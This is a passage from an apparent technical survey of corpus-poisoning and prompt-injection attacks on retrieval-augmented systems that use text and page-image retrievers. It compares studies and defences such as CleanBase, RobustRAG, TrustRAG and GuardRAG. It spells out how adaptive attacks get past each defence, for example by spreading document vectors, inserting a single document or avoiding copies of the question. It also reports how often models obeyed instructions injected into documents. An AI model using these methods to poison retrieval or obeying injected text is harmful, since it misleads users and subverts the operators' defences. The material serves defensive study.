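Some of these differences probably make DSE look more exposed than its format alone would. A screenshot often covers several subjects, so its vector may match a specific question less closely than the vector of a short passage about that subject. An adversarial document then needs a lower score to reach the top results. DSE's collection is also less than half the size, although the other experiments on collection size suggest that this matters little. Differences in scoring have the opposite effect. Part of Contriever's weakness comes from its use of the inner product rather than from its text format, because the inner product lets an attacker raise a document's score by making its vector longer.

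The text attack may also have more room to improve than the pixel attack. HotFlip often tests poor candidates, and later searches found better passages for some retrievers. *TROPT* (2026), a framework for optimising text, reports attacks that placed ten passages in the MS MARCO collection and succeeded on 72% to 76% of held-out queries, both for the public model E5-base-v2 and for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which attackers can reach only through an API. The attacker optimised on 61 queries from a targeted set and tested on another 62. This is much easier than attacking every NQ question, so these figures don't contradict DSE's 41.9%. But they show that DPR's 0% is weak evidence of how exposed text retrievers are to a better search aimed at fewer queries.

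### How much freedom an image gives the attacker

The freedom to alter the document is the difference most closely tied to format. One way to measure it is to count the possible documents and take the logarithm to base 2, which gives a number of bits. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so a 50-token passage has

$$50 \times \log_2 30{,}522 \approx 50 \times 14.90 \approx 745 \text{ bits}$$

Qiao and colleagues reproduced ColPali with a base model that takes images of 448 × 448 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, and each value has 256 levels, or 8 bits. One page image therefore has

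$$448 \times 448 \times 3 \times 8 = 4{,}816{,}896 \text{ bits}$$

This is about 6,500 times as many as the passage has. A text would need about 323,000 tokens to match it. The original DSE model uses images of 1344 × 1344 pixels, which gives 43.4 million bits, or about 58,000 times the passage's figure. (The version that Zhuang and colleagues attacked uses a Qwen2 base model. *Structural Anchor Pruning* (2026) describes this model family as accepting images at varying resolutions, so the exact number for that attack may differ.)

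| Document | Changeable values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Passage of 50 tokens | 50 | 745 |
| Passage of 250 tokens | 250 | 3,724 |
| ColPali page, budget of 8/255 | 602,112 | at most 2.5 million |
| ColPali page, no budget | 602,112 | 4.8 million |
| DSE page, no budget | 5.4 million | 43.4 million |

The third row uses the perturbation budget from *One Pic is All it Takes*, which lets each colour value move up or down by at most 8 levels. Each value can therefore take up to 17 levels, or about 4.1 bits.

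These bit counts poorly predict how well an attack works. A passage with 745 bits reached the top 20 for most questions on Contriever, while images with up to 2.5 million bits never ranked first for unseen AI queries on ColPali. More bits don't necessarily help within one format either. Against Contriever-ms, making passages longer than 20 tokens did not improve the attack. On DSE, restricting the attack to a margin that probably covers about a third of the image lowered the top-ten success rate by only two percentage points.

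A vector of 768 numbers, like DPR's, takes 24,576 bits if the index stores each number in 32 bits. There are far fewer 50-token passages than possible vectors of this size, so a text attacker often can't match a chosen vector exactly. Possible images far outnumber these vectors, which is a reason to expect pixel attacks to get closer to their targets. It doesn't guarantee that every vector can be produced by some image.

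A result from the earlier study of Vec2Text suggests that getting closer to the target is only part of the explanation. The researchers put ten average query vectors directly into a text retriever's index, and at least one reached the top ten for 20.6% of NQ questions. On DSE, a single image reached the top ten for twice as many questions, even though the attacker could influence its vector only through pixels. Average vectors aren't necessarily the best choice, and the collections differ. But DSE's vector space, or the way its genuine pages match questions, probably makes it easier for one document to rank for many questions. If so, some of DSE's exposure would remain even if an attacker had much less control over the pixels.

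### Two findings on ColPali

Zhuang and colleagues' image reached the top ten for 26.4% of unseen questions on ColPali. In *One Pic is All it Takes*, the universal images never ranked first for the AI queries. These results are not directly comparable, because one measures top-ten placement and the other first place, and the attacks differed in several other ways.

Both studies also used the same collection of pages about artificial intelligence, so their results can be compared more closely. Zhuang and colleagues inserted an image optimised on Wikipedia questions, while the other study used queries from the collection itself.

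| | Zhuang and colleagues, Wikipedia | Zhuang and colleagues, AI pages | *One Pic is All it Takes*, AI pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation budget | none | none | 8/255 |
| Must also control the answer | no | no | yes |
| Queries used for optimisation | about 30,000 | about 30,000 from Wikipedia | 80 about AI |
| Test queries | 3,610 | 100 | 20 |
| Pages in the collection | 1.2 million | 1,000 | 1,000 |
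| ColPali version | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Success@1, % | 10.3 | not reported | 0 |
| Success@5, % | 20.5 | 12.0 | 5–6 |

On the same collection and at the same *k*, the results are 12% and 5–6%. An earlier version of *One Pic is All it Takes* reported 10%, which was two of the 20 test queries for one image. With samples this small, the studies' results for the AI pages barely conflict.

A likely reason the AI figures are lower than the Wikipedia figure is that the genuine pages match the AI queries very well. Before the attack, ColPali ranked the correct page in its top five for 98% of them. Zhuang and colleagues' image also had to work on queries from a different domain, which may have made the attack harder. Both explanations are inferences, since neither study varied one factor at a time. The size of the collection can't explain the difference, because fewer competing pages should make an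 attack easier.

The budget and the second objective probably account for much of the remaining difference. An attacker who can change each colour value by only 3% of its range has less control over the page's vectors and must use some of it to produce the answer. In the earlier version of the study, one image within the budget ranked first on ColPali for all five related target queries, but at the expense of the second objective, since the generated answers were nothing like the attacker's text.

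The effect of using 80 queries instead of 30,000 is harder to predict. A small set can produce an image that works only on those queries. But the 80 queries were all about AI, like the test queries, and one subject should be easier to cover than all of Wikipedia. A useful experiment would repeat Zhuang and colleagues' attack with a budget of 8/255 and without trying to control the answer. If success on the Wikipedia questions stayed near 26%, the budget would not be the explanation.

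Some evidence suggests that ColPali's scoring rule, MaxSim, contributes to its resistance. *One Pic is All it Takes* tested replacements for MaxSim, such as averaging all the similarities instead of taking the maximum, and concluded that MaxSim was partly responsible. Qiao and colleagues suggest that the special tokens ColPali adds to each query may also help, because the model matches these as well as the query's own words. They didn't test this with an attack, but removing the special tokens from the scoring hardly changed ColPali's ordinary retrieval performance.

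### The same pictures, indexed as captions and as images

*Vis-Poison* comes closer to a controlled comparison of formats because it puts the same poisoned pictures into both kinds of index. For each question, a vision-language model plans an edit that would make a relevant photograph support a false answer. An image-editing model makes the edit, and the vision-language model checks the result. A single attempt produced a usable picture for 4,416 of 6,046 questions, and the researchers tested 1,260 of these pictures.

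The caption route uses a vision-language model to describe each photograph and a text retriever, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, to embed the description. The direct route uses an image retriever to embed the photograph itself. An attack succeeds at retrieval only if the poisoned picture ranks first. The table gives averages over nine captioning models and three image retrievers, calculated from the study's figures, with the range in brackets.

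| Background collection | Number of photographs | Captions, % | Direct embedding, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 1,000 | 89 (81–93) | 92 (89–95) |
| COCO | 30,000 | 72 (57–80) | 76 (67–84) |
| Flickr30k | 1,000 | 96 (91–98) | 94 (91–97) |
| Flickr30k | 30,000 | 80 (67–88) | 78 (71–88) |

Direct embedding was slightly more exposed on COCO and slightly less exposed on Flickr30k. These differences are small compared with the range within each route, which reaches 23 points for captions on the larger COCO collection. Changing the captioning model could therefore matter more than changing the format.

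The edits survive captioning because captions usually leave out small details. If someone asks how many toes a rooster has, the attacker can edit its feet, and the caption will probably still say only that the picture shows a rooster. The answering model then receives the edited photograph with the question and uses the feet to answer. Caption-based retrieval and direct embedding both pass on the photograph rather than the caption, so the final attack success rates were also similar. With 30,000 COCO photographs, they ranged from 40% to 59% for captions and from 46% to 61% for direct embedding, depending on the models.

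This result doesn't settle the question for documents. A caption is a short summary, while OCR is meant to reproduce every word on a page. The study also didn't use optimised pixels, which are the reason to suspect that page-image retrievers are more exposed. The background photographs weren't chosen to answer the test questions, so an edited picture of a rare bird may have had few close competitors. The comparison does show that turning pictures into text before indexing them offers little protection when an attacker uses realistic, relevant content.

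### The same instructions, as text and as page images

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, also held the content fixed. They inserted an instruction to the language model into 191 documents with accompanying questions, then supplied the same wording either as text or as rendered page images. The model received each document directly, so the study measures answers and not retrieval.

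The instructions were to append a marker to the answer, put it in a certain format, or replace it with a fixed phrase. The table shows how often each model followed the instructions, in percent, with the text result before the image result.

| Model | Append | Format | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74 → 5 | 72 → 11 | 99 → 78 |
| GPT-5-nano | 78 → 0 | 72 → 0 | 30 → 1 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2 → 0 | 5 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
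| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94 → 47 | 98 → 60 | 31 → 0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65 → 4 | 62 → 2 | 0 → 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 65 → 1 | 89 → 7 | 4 → 0 |

Page images were safer than text at this stage, the opposite of what Zhuang and colleagues claim about retrieval, but the protection was uneven. Qwen still replaced its answer in 78% of cases, and in a separate test, larger type and higher image resolution each raised the replacement rate by more than 25 percentage points. Attackers can also try several wordings, and after eight attempts, the gap between text and images for Qwen on the append instruction shrank from 37 percentage points to 3. Gemini followed the same pattern for appending and formatting, while GPT-5-nano kept a significant gap for all three instructions.

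Poor legibility doesn't fully explain why the models ignored instructions in page images. When asked to transcribe the inserted passage, Gemini copied more than 90% of the append and format instructions correctly, but it obeyed far fewer of them. Experiments on Qwen's internals suggest that it processes text and image instructions differently. When the researchers blocked the rest of the model from attending to the instruction's tokens, Qwen stopped obeying text instructions completely. The same block had little effect on image instructions because the vision encoder had already spread the information across the page. Qwen stopped obeying those when the researchers blocked attention to the whole page.

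These results probably don't extend to false statements. On the original questions, the models' accuracy with page images was between 93% and 102% of their accuracy with text. They were about as good at finding facts in either format, and can presumably find false statements on page images too.

### Whether OCR would remove a pixel attack

If an operator ran OCR on an adversarial page image and indexed only the text, the optimised pixels would have no direct effect on the document's vector. The margin method leaves the original page intact, so OCR should return roughly the original text, unless it mistakes some of the coloured noise for characters. The page would then rank about where its seed document ranked, which was near the bottom of 1.2 million pages in Zhuang and colleagues' main experiments.

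Heavy noise over the page could damage the OCR output, but random mistakes are unlikely to raise the page's score for thousands of questions. An attacker could instead optimise the pixels to make the OCR model produce chosen words. Sun, Li and colleagues tried this in a pilot on DeepSeek-OCR without access to its weights. Their attempt failed, but an attacker with the weights might do better.

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have run OCR on pixel-poisoned pages and then measured where their text ranks. Anyone with Zhuang and colleagues' images could do this with little effort. Until someone does, the claim that OCR removes the attack is a well-founded but untested prediction.

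Liu and colleagues measured how OCR affects written instructions and found that it increased the risk. They replaced page images with OCR transcripts for 89 documents and gave them to Qwen. The model obeyed the append and format instructions 1.1% of the time with page images, 41.8% with the transcripts, and 71.0% with the original text. Recognition errors mostly stopped the model from reproducing the attacker's marker exactly and did much less to stop it from obeying.

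OCR would therefore probably remove an attack made of noise but preserve one made of words. It would also preserve the attack in the pictures that Gemini and GPT-5 drew for *One Pic is All it Takes*, if those pictures succeeded because of the text in them, as the researchers believe. An operator who extracts the PDF's text layer instead of running OCR would also avoid pixel attacks, but would let in hidden text that a page-image retriever never receives. Which system is more exposed depends on whether attackers are likely to use optimised pixels, visible words or hidden text.

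### An experiment that would isolate format

Qiao and colleagues compared OCR text with page images using the same model weights and pages. Attacking their DSE-Qwen2 and ColQwen2 models in both formats would be a good start. However, both models were trained to match queries with page images, so genuine pages rank worse as OCR text. This could make text look more exposed than it would be with a retriever trained for text.

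A stricter experiment would start with two copies of the same vision-language model. Researchers would fine-tune one on page images and the other on OCR text from the same pages, with the same queries. The training set that Qiao and colleagues used for ColPali has 127,460 pairs of queries and documents, and they managed the training on four graphics processors. The experiment would then:

1. Build two indexes from the same pages, one with images and one with OCR text. A third could use the PDFs' text layers with the text-trained copy.
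2. Insert the same number of adversarial documents into each, optimised on the same queries and starting from the same seed documents.
3. Allow the same computing time for each attack, and use the best available search for each format instead of comparing a strong pixel attack with basic HotFlip.
4. Make the attacker submit a file, so that rendering, compression and OCR act on the attack as they would in use.
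5. Measure success@*k* for the same values of *k* on the same unseen queries, along with how well each index retrieves genuine pages.

Even with equal computing time, an attacker will always have more values to change in an image than in text, and the experiment should measure the effect of that difference. An attacker who has to keep the page readable has fewer options than one who can cover it with coloured noise, so the researchers should run each attack with and without a requirement that people can still read the page.

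The remaining choices can follow Sung and colleagues, who set the attacker's knowledge of the queries separately from the number of queries under attack and leave the generated answer out of the measurement. The same approach would allow a fair test with one known query, a group of related queries, and thousands of unseen ones. Testing all three matters because ColPali's apparent exposure changes so much between them.

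The test also needs enough queries. If the true success rate is 30%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points with 20 queries, 4.6 with 100 and 0.8 with 3,610. Most of the ViDoRe benchmark's collections have too few queries to detect a moderate difference between formats, but the Wikipedia screenshot collection has enough.

Two more tests would help explain any difference. First, the researchers could insert average query vectors directly into both indexes, as in the Vec2Text study. If these vectors succeeded more often in the image index, the image-trained retriever's vector space would be easier to exploit regardless of how the attacker made the document. If they succeeded equally often in both indexes but adversarial page images succeeded more often than adversarial passages, the attacker's control over pixels would be the more likely cause. Second, the researchers could run OCR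 on the adversarial page images for the text index and print the adversarial passages on pages for the image index. This would show whether OCR removes a pixel attack, and whether text that fools a text retriever still works as an image.

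## Defences and how attackers adapt to them

An operator can try to stop corpus poisoning when a file arrives, while documents are in the index, during the search, or after the search but before the model generates an answer. Researchers built most of these defences for text. Several look strong against older attacks but much weaker against adaptive attacks, which attackers design with the defence in mind.

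### When a file arrives

A provenance check records who supplied each document, so that the operator can reject unknown sources or send their files to a reviewer. It doesn't depend on how the attacker made the document, so it works for both passages and page images. It fails when a poisoned document comes through a source the operator trusts, such as a Wikipedia edit or an employee's account. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, assume that a defender can't control every contribution to a collection and so can't keep out every poisoned document. Strict checks also shrink the collection, because nobody has vetted most of the open web.

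An operator who indexes extracted text can render each page, run OCR on the image and compare the result with the text layer. A large difference suggests hidden text or a font that decodes to the wrong characters. Rendering with OCR takes over 20 seconds a file. A static scanner, which searches the file's code for the extraction gaps Liu and Ming catalogued, takes under 0.3 seconds because it doesn't render the page. On one machine, a million files would take the scanner less than three and a half days, compared with more than seven months for rendering with OCR.

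Both checks can raise false alarms, because OCR misreads genuine pages and many legitimate files contain text that readers don't see. A scanner also misses any trick its makers don't know about. Neither check detects a false statement that is visible on the page, and neither helps a page-image retriever, which never receives the text layer.

### Filtering single documents in the index

HotFlip passages have two unusual properties, and Zhong and colleagues built a filter for each. The first is that the text is gibberish. They used GPT-2, an early language model, to score ten adversarial passages and a set of ordinary Wikipedia passages. The average probability per token separated the two groups almost perfectly.

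A perplexity filter works only when attackers write improbable text. On the Quora collection, Li and Lupart found that HotFlip documents were easy to distinguish from genuine ones by perplexity, but documents produced by their own continuous-space attack were hard to distinguish. Fluent attacks such as PoisonedRAG and Confundo are even harder to detect this way.

The second property is the long vectors that raise these passages' scores with Contriever. Zhong and colleagues therefore shortened every passage vector longer than a limit $\alpha$:

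$$E_{\text{clip}}(p) = E(p)\,\frac{\min(\|E(p)\|,\, \alpha)}{\|E(p)\|}$$

With a length limit of 1.75, an adversarial vector of length 8.51 shrinks to 1.75 and keeps its direction, while a normal vector of length 1.69 doesn't change. The adversarial vector was about five times as long as the normal one, and is now only slightly longer. The formula printed in the paper has the fraction upside down, which would lengthen long vectors.

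The table shows the effect on Contriever with NQ questions.

| Limit on vector length | Attack success@20, % | Top-20 retrieval accuracy without an attack, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 56.7 |
| 2.25 | 7.2 | 52.4 |
| 2.00 | 3.2 | 52.6 |
| 1.75 | 0.6 | 53.4 |
| 1.50 | 0.2 | 52.2 |
| Close to 0 (same as cosine similarity) | 0.0 | 49.8 |

Clipping passage vectors to a maximum length of 1.75 almost eliminates the attack and lowers ordinary accuracy by 3.3 points. But these figures don't include passages that an attacker optimised against the clipped vectors. Attackers have also poisoned several retrievers that score by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, so clipping removes one weakness of Contriever and similar models but doesn't make dense retrieval safe.

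### Looking for groups of similar documents

An attacker who wants to control an answer often inserts several documents for the same question, and these documents tend to resemble one another. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanBase*, search the whole collection for such groups before the system goes into use. Their method

1. turns each document into a vector and links it to its ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity,
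2. samples half of the links, computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their similarities, and keeps only links above $\mu + 2.5\sigma$, and
3. removes every document in a clique, which is a group of at least three documents that all have links to one another.

Suppose the mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.08, so CleanBase links two documents only if their similarity is above 0.90. Three documents with pairwise similarities of 0.93, 0.94 and 0.91 form a clique, and CleanBase deletes all three. If the last similarity were 0.89, they would not form a clique and CleanBase would keep all three.

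Jin and colleagues tested the method on six collections, mostly with five poisoned documents per question. The table gives averages in percent. An answer attack succeeds if the language model gives the attacker's answer. The results for the two adaptive attacks come from a separate run.

| Attack | Poisoned documents missed | Answer attack success, no defence | Answer attack success, CleanBase |
|---|---|---|---|
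| PoisonedRAG without the retriever's weights | 5.7 | 52.7 | 8.3 |
| PoisonedRAG with the weights | 34.2 | 58.3 | 29.5 |
| GASLITE | 0.0 | 74.2 | 0.0 |
| Phantom, which builds passages around triggers | 16.5 | 40.2 | 11.5 |
| Adaptive: reworded PoisonedRAG documents | 20.3 | 46.8 | 20.0 |
| Adaptive: documents optimised to differ | 96.1 | 38.7 | 37.3 |

CleanBase removes about 1.9% of genuine documents, or about 48,000 documents on NQ and 209,000 on HotpotQA. This barely affects retrieval for ordinary test questions, because other documents usually contain the same facts. The share of questions with a relevant document among the top five results fell from 66.0% to 65.7%.

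The researchers also generated questions from genuine documents that at least one of three detectors had wrongly flagged. On these questions, the share of relevant documents retrieved fell from 93.8% to 85.0% on average, and from 100% to 78.3% on SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts. Losses are likely to be closer to these figures in a collection that holds each fact only once.

How well CleanBase detects poisoned documents depends heavily on the embedding model it uses to compare them. On NQ, it missed 9.6% of PoisonedRAG documents with Contriever-ms and 92.6% with ANCE.

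In the last row of the table, the attacker knows how the detector works and optimises the documents to match the question without resembling each other. CleanBase then makes almost no difference. Jin and colleagues point out that adapting makes the attack less effective, since the same attack without the adaptation succeeded 48.8% of the time in that run. The defence therefore lowers a well-informed attacker's success rate by about 11 points in total. An attacker can also insert just two documents per question, which can never form a clique. On FiQA, going from five documents to two lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate from 42% to 29%, and adding CleanBase didn't lower it further.

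The study leaves out attacks, such as Zhong and colleagues', that aim each passage at a different group of questions. Those passages may be too different from one another to form cliques.

### Training the retriever on poisoned examples

An operator can train the retriever to score poisoned documents lower instead of removing them. Li and Lupart took 7,000 pairs of a query and a relevant passage from MS MARCO, used their own attack to make one adversarial version of each passage, and trained the SimLM retriever to rank these versions below the genuine passages.

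Their attack's success rate fell on every dataset, by an average of 7.9% in relative terms. A reduction of that size on TREC DL 19 would lower the rate from 98.4% to about 91%. These rates use the same lenient success measure as their transfer test. Average nDCG@10 for ordinary retrieval rose by 0.002, so the training does not appear to reduce accuracy.

Computing time is the main practical limit. Generating 7,000 documents one after another on a single processor takes nearly ten days, at about two minutes each. Li and Lupart call the experiment preliminary. It covers one retriever and one attack, and doesn't show whether the training helps against HotFlip or fluent text.

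### During the search

Passages optimised against a dense retriever rarely rank well under BM25, because they don't contain the words of the question. An operator can therefore run both searches and merge the results. A common rule gives each document 1/(60 + rank) points per search and adds them up. An adversarial passage that ranks first in the dense search and is absent from the BM25 results gets 1/61, or about 0.016. A genuine passage that ranks tenth in both gets 2/70, or about 0.029, so it ranks higher in the merged list. The adversarial passage can still reach the top results if few genuine passages appear in both lists.

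Hybrid search gives little protection against an attacker who knows the question, because a document that repeats the question scores well in both of the searches it merges. A hybrid system returned Confundo's texts almost every time.

Pathmanathan and colleagues proposed two other defences for this stage in 2025. RAGPart splits documents into parts to limit how much a poisoned part can affect the ranking. RAGMask hides some of a document's tokens and looks for an unusually large change in its similarity to the query. It is well suited to detecting passages that an attacker optimised token by token, because a few tokens may account for much of their similarity to the query. It should be less effective against fluent text on the right subject, because many ordinary words contribute to that text's relevance.

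### Answering from each passage separately

Once a poisoned document reaches the language model's prompt, it can influence how the model reads everything else there. RobustRAG (Xiang et al., 2024) prevents this by dividing the retrieved passages into groups, having the model answer from each group alone, and combining the answers by voting.

One defence is to have the model answer from each retrieved passage separately, then take a vote. If one of five passages is poisoned, the attacker controls only one vote, and the correct answer still wins if the other four passages lead to it. This defence is guaranteed to work whatever the poisoned passages say, as long as they are a minority and enough genuine passages support the correct answer.

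In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested RobustRAG alongside their own defence, with ten candidate passages per question. The table shows how often, in percent, Llama-2-13B gave the attacker's answer.

| Collection | Poisoned passages | No defence | RobustRAG | GuardRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 3 | 74 | 33 | 3 |
| NQ | 3 | 68 | 30 | 4 |
| MS MARCO | 3 | 72 | 20 | 12 |
| HotpotQA | 5 | 77 | 62 | 6 |
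| NQ | 5 | 80 | 76 | 2 |
| MS MARCO | 5 | 87 | 72 | 8 |

RobustRAG cut the attack's success rate by more than half when three of ten passages were poisoned. It lost most of that protection when five were poisoned, because the attacker then controlled half the votes. With GPT-4o on MS MARCO, an attack with five poisoned passages succeeded more often against RobustRAG (37%) than against no defence (23%).

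RobustRAG does much better when there is only one poisoned document. In tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues on NQ with GPT-4o-mini, it reduced the success rates of five single-document attacks from 49–86% to 12–16%. The remaining rates were almost the same for all five, so some of these successes may be ordinary mistakes that happen to contain the attacker's answer. On HotpotQA, the attacks still succeeded 31–35% of the time. Many HotpotQA questions combine facts from two articles, so passages read one at a time may not yield enough correct answers to outvote the false one.

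Having the model answer from each document separately is slow. Jin and colleagues found that ReliabilityRAG, a related method that also does this and checks whether the answers agree, took 163 seconds per question, compared with 8 seconds for an ordinary system.

### Deleting suspicious groups from the results

TrustRAG (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removes unusually tight clusters of retrieved passages, then discards passages that conflict with what the language model learned in training. In Jin and colleagues' tests, it reduced answer attack success to about 9% on average, the same as CleanBase.

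It does much more harm on clean data. On the questions from wrongly flagged documents, it retrieved only 31.6% of the relevant HotpotQA documents, down from 96.4%. Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CamoDocs*, tested TrustRAG on NeoQA, a set of questions about fictional events that a model can't answer from memory. With no attack, TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29.1% to 5.8%. They report that the loss is not specific to TrustRAG's default threshold. This defence does the most damage when the model doesn't have the information itself, which is largely when people use retrieval.

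GuardRAG relies only on the geometry of the results and doesn't consult the model's own knowledge. It retrieves ten passages instead of five, drops near-identical copies and measures each remaining passage's distance to its nearest neighbour. It sorts these distances and sets a threshold in the middle of the largest gap. If the distances are 0.30, 0.30, 0.33, 0.35, 0.71 and 0.75, the largest gap is between 0.35 and 0.71, and the threshold is 0.53. Clustering at this distance groups the passages that are close together. GuardRAG then scores each cluster by

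$$S = \cos(q, \mu)\cdot \log(n+1)\cdot \frac{1}{\bar{d}}$$

where $q$ is the query's vector, $\mu$ is the cluster's centre, $n$ is its number of passages and $\bar{d}$ is their average distance from the centre. (A tiny constant prevents division by zero.) Five poisoned passages with a cosine of 0.8 and an average distance of 0.2 score 0.8 × 1.79 × 5 = 7.2. Three genuine passages with the same cosine and an average distance of 0.4 score 0.8 × 1.39 × 2.5 = 2.8. GuardRAG deletes the highest-scoring cluster that has at least three passages.

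Retrieving extra passages matters because filtering leaves the model with fewer to answer from. In a test on HotpotQA with three poisoned passages, filtering the usual five results cut attack success from 76% to 8%, but the model answered only 60% of questions correctly. Retrieving ten passages before filtering raised accuracy to 86%.

The scoring rule has no minimum, so GuardRAG deletes a cluster of at least three passages even when all of them are genuine. In ordinary searches without poison, it removed 11.4% of the documents, and accuracy was 90%. Genuine sources that agree with each other look much like a coordinated attack, and when the results included paraphrases of correct passages, GuardRAG removed 35.6% of the documents and accuracy fell to 72%.

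Jiao and colleagues also let an attacker use GuardRAG's output to choose the five least concentrated of 15 candidate passages. The attack succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 6% for ordinary PoisonedRAG passages and 77% without a defence.

TRACE, the method in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, compares retrieved documents by their words instead of their vectors. It uses the language model's gradients to find the words in each document that most influence the answer, and raises an alarm if the same words keep recurring. With settings that balance missed attacks against false alarms, it detected 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. The false alarm rate was 39% on 17 questions for which at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer. TRACE also needs the language model's weights, so an operator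 can't use it with a model that is available only through a commercial interface.

### Why one poisoned document is harder to find

Methods that search for groups of documents can do little against an attacker who inserts only one, because it has no others to cluster with. CleanBase and GuardRAG both ignore groups of fewer than three. With the balanced settings, TRACE considers a phrase only if it is influential in at least four of the five retrieved documents. A lone poisoned document about the right subject may also lie among genuine ones in the vector space, so its position need not look unusual.

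Using only one document weakens an attack less than the CleanBase results suggest. Zhurekbay and colleagues limited the attacker to a single text of at most 100 words per question and kept only questions that the clean system answered correctly. With no defence in place, the five attacks they tested succeeded between 25% and 99% of the time across eight language models and three collections.

The attacks make a false answer credible in different ways. PoisonedRAG asserts it, AuthChain adds invented citations, and CorruptRAG presents the answer as an update to older information. PIA-direct injects an instruction. DenialRAG, the researchers' own attack, names the correct answer and gives a reason to reject it. The table shows success rates in percent for NQ questions with GPT-4o-mini.

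| Attack | No defence | Query paraphrasing | Sceptical instructions | TrustRAG | RobustRAG | AstuteRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 49 | 48 | 21 | 43 | 13 | 21 |
| AuthChain | 73 | 68 | 45 | 43 | 16 | 28 |
| PIA-direct | 86 | 91 | 25 | 75 | 14 | 15 |
| CorruptRAG | 79 | 81 | 41 | 66 | 13 | 20 |
| DenialRAG | 84 | 76 | 46 | 48 | 12 | 33 |

Paraphrasing rewords the user's question before the search so that a document written for the original wording might no longer match. It barely helped, because a reworded question has about the same meaning and therefore a similar vector. TrustRAG left PIA-direct at 75% and PoisonedRAG at 43%, much weaker protection than it gave against groups of documents.

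AstuteRAG prompts the language model to reconcile the retrieved passages with its own knowledge before answering, so its effect depends on the model. On NQ, it reduced DenialRAG's success rate from 69% to 8% with GPT-5.2, but only from 89% to 77% with Mistral-7B.

### Assumptions that attackers can break

Many defences assume that a language model will discount a passage that contradicts what it learned in training. DenialRAG's passages openly reject the correct answer. When Zhurekbay and colleagues removed this rejection, the attack's success fell by 17 points on average across four models and three collections, so an explicit rejection can lead a model to abandon a correct answer it learned in training.

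The results for sceptical instructions fit this explanation, since the instructions reduced PIA-direct from 86% to 25% but left DenialRAG at 46%. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that TrustRAG's filter may fail for the same reason, when a passage explains away its conflict with the model's knowledge. Their figures for GPT-4o-mini don't support this, because TrustRAG reduced DenialRAG by 36 points and PIA-direct by only 11.

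Many attacks copy the user's question into the poisoned document to get it retrieved. In *CamoDocs*, Jung and colleagues show that a simple filter can counter these attacks by removing any retrieved document that contains a near-copy of the question. Against this filter, PoisonedRAG, PIA and CorruptRAG each succeeded less than 12% of the time, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. The filter would probably catch DenialRAG too, since its documents also begin with the question.

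Jung and colleagues then built an attack without the copied question. Its documents mix false content with harmless text on the subject, and the attacker changes some of the harmless words so that the documents' vectors spread out. This removes the near-copy that the filter is designed to detect and the tight cluster that TrustRAG relies on. The attacker uses a different, public model to choose the changes, so they don't need access to the target retriever.

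With ten poisoned documents per question on HotpotQA, the attack succeeded 61.8% of the time on GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% on Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged over the defences in the study. The poisoned documents can also make up at least half of the retrieved passages, which breaks RobustRAG's assumption that they are a minority. TrustRAG was the strongest of the seven defences, but it also removes most of the evidence on NeoQA.

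When Jung and colleagues put the question back into their documents, attack success rose against several defences but dropped sharply against the near-copy filter. An operator can exploit this trade-off by combining defences. A near-copy filter pushes attackers towards documents that rank less reliably, and voting limits the influence of any that still get through. But combining defences doesn't always add much. When Jin and colleagues paired CleanBase with a language model trained to resist injected instructions, average success for PoisonedRAG with weights fell only from 29.5% to 24.7%.

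### Defences for page images

Filters that read text can't detect optimised pixels. *One Pic is All it Takes* tested three defences that don't need the document's text: passing more pages (a larger *k*) to the vision-language model, using a model as a judge, and paraphrasing the query. It also retrained its attack against larger values of *k* and against the judge.

An attacker with the models' weights can adapt in this way because the attack already minimises a sum of losses. To prepare for a larger *k*, the attacker includes other pages in the model's input while optimising the image, so that the model still gives the false answer when it also sees genuine evidence. For a judge, the attacker can add a term that rewards a favourable verdict. But every extra goal has to be met within the same perturbation budget. It was already hard to make images for ColPali that met two goals, so a judge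 with different weights could still make the attack harder. A judge whose weights the attacker doesn't have should be harder to fool, since the optimised images transferred poorly between models.

Paraphrasing a user's query may help against an image optimised for one exact question, but an image optimised on thousands of questions doesn't depend on the wording of any one of them.

Some text defences could carry over to images. CleanBase and GuardRAG work on vectors, so they could group page images as easily as passages, but they would still miss a single poisoned document. Voting also needs no text, because a vision-language model can answer from one page at a time. Operators could combine page-image retrieval with keyword search over the pages' OCR text, since optimised noise contains no words for BM25 to match. This would reintroduce OCR errors and wouldn't stop an image with the question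 printed on it. These are predictions from how the methods work, as their published results come from text.

| Defence | Text | Page images | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance checks | yes | yes | use a trusted source |
| Comparing the text layer with the rendered page | yes | not needed, since the retriever never reads the text layer | put the poison in visible text |
| Perplexity filter | yes | no | write fluent text |
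| Limiting vector length | yes, for inner-product scoring | in principle, for inner-product scoring | match the query's direction more closely |
| CleanBase | yes | in principle | insert fewer than three documents, or make them differ |
| Training on adversarial documents | yes, with a small effect so far | in principle | use a different attack |
| Adding keyword search | yes | only with OCR text | include the question's words |
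| RAGPart and RAGMask | yes | not as designed | spread relevance over the whole text |
| Near-copy filter | yes | only with OCR text | avoid repeating the question |
| RobustRAG | yes | in principle | fill at least half of the retrieved results |
| TrustRAG and GuardRAG | yes | in principle | insert one document, or spread the vectors |
| TRACE | yes | not as designed | insert one document |
| Larger *k* or a model as judge | yes | yes | optimise against the defence |
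| Query paraphrasing | yes, with little effect | yes | target the meaning instead of the wording |
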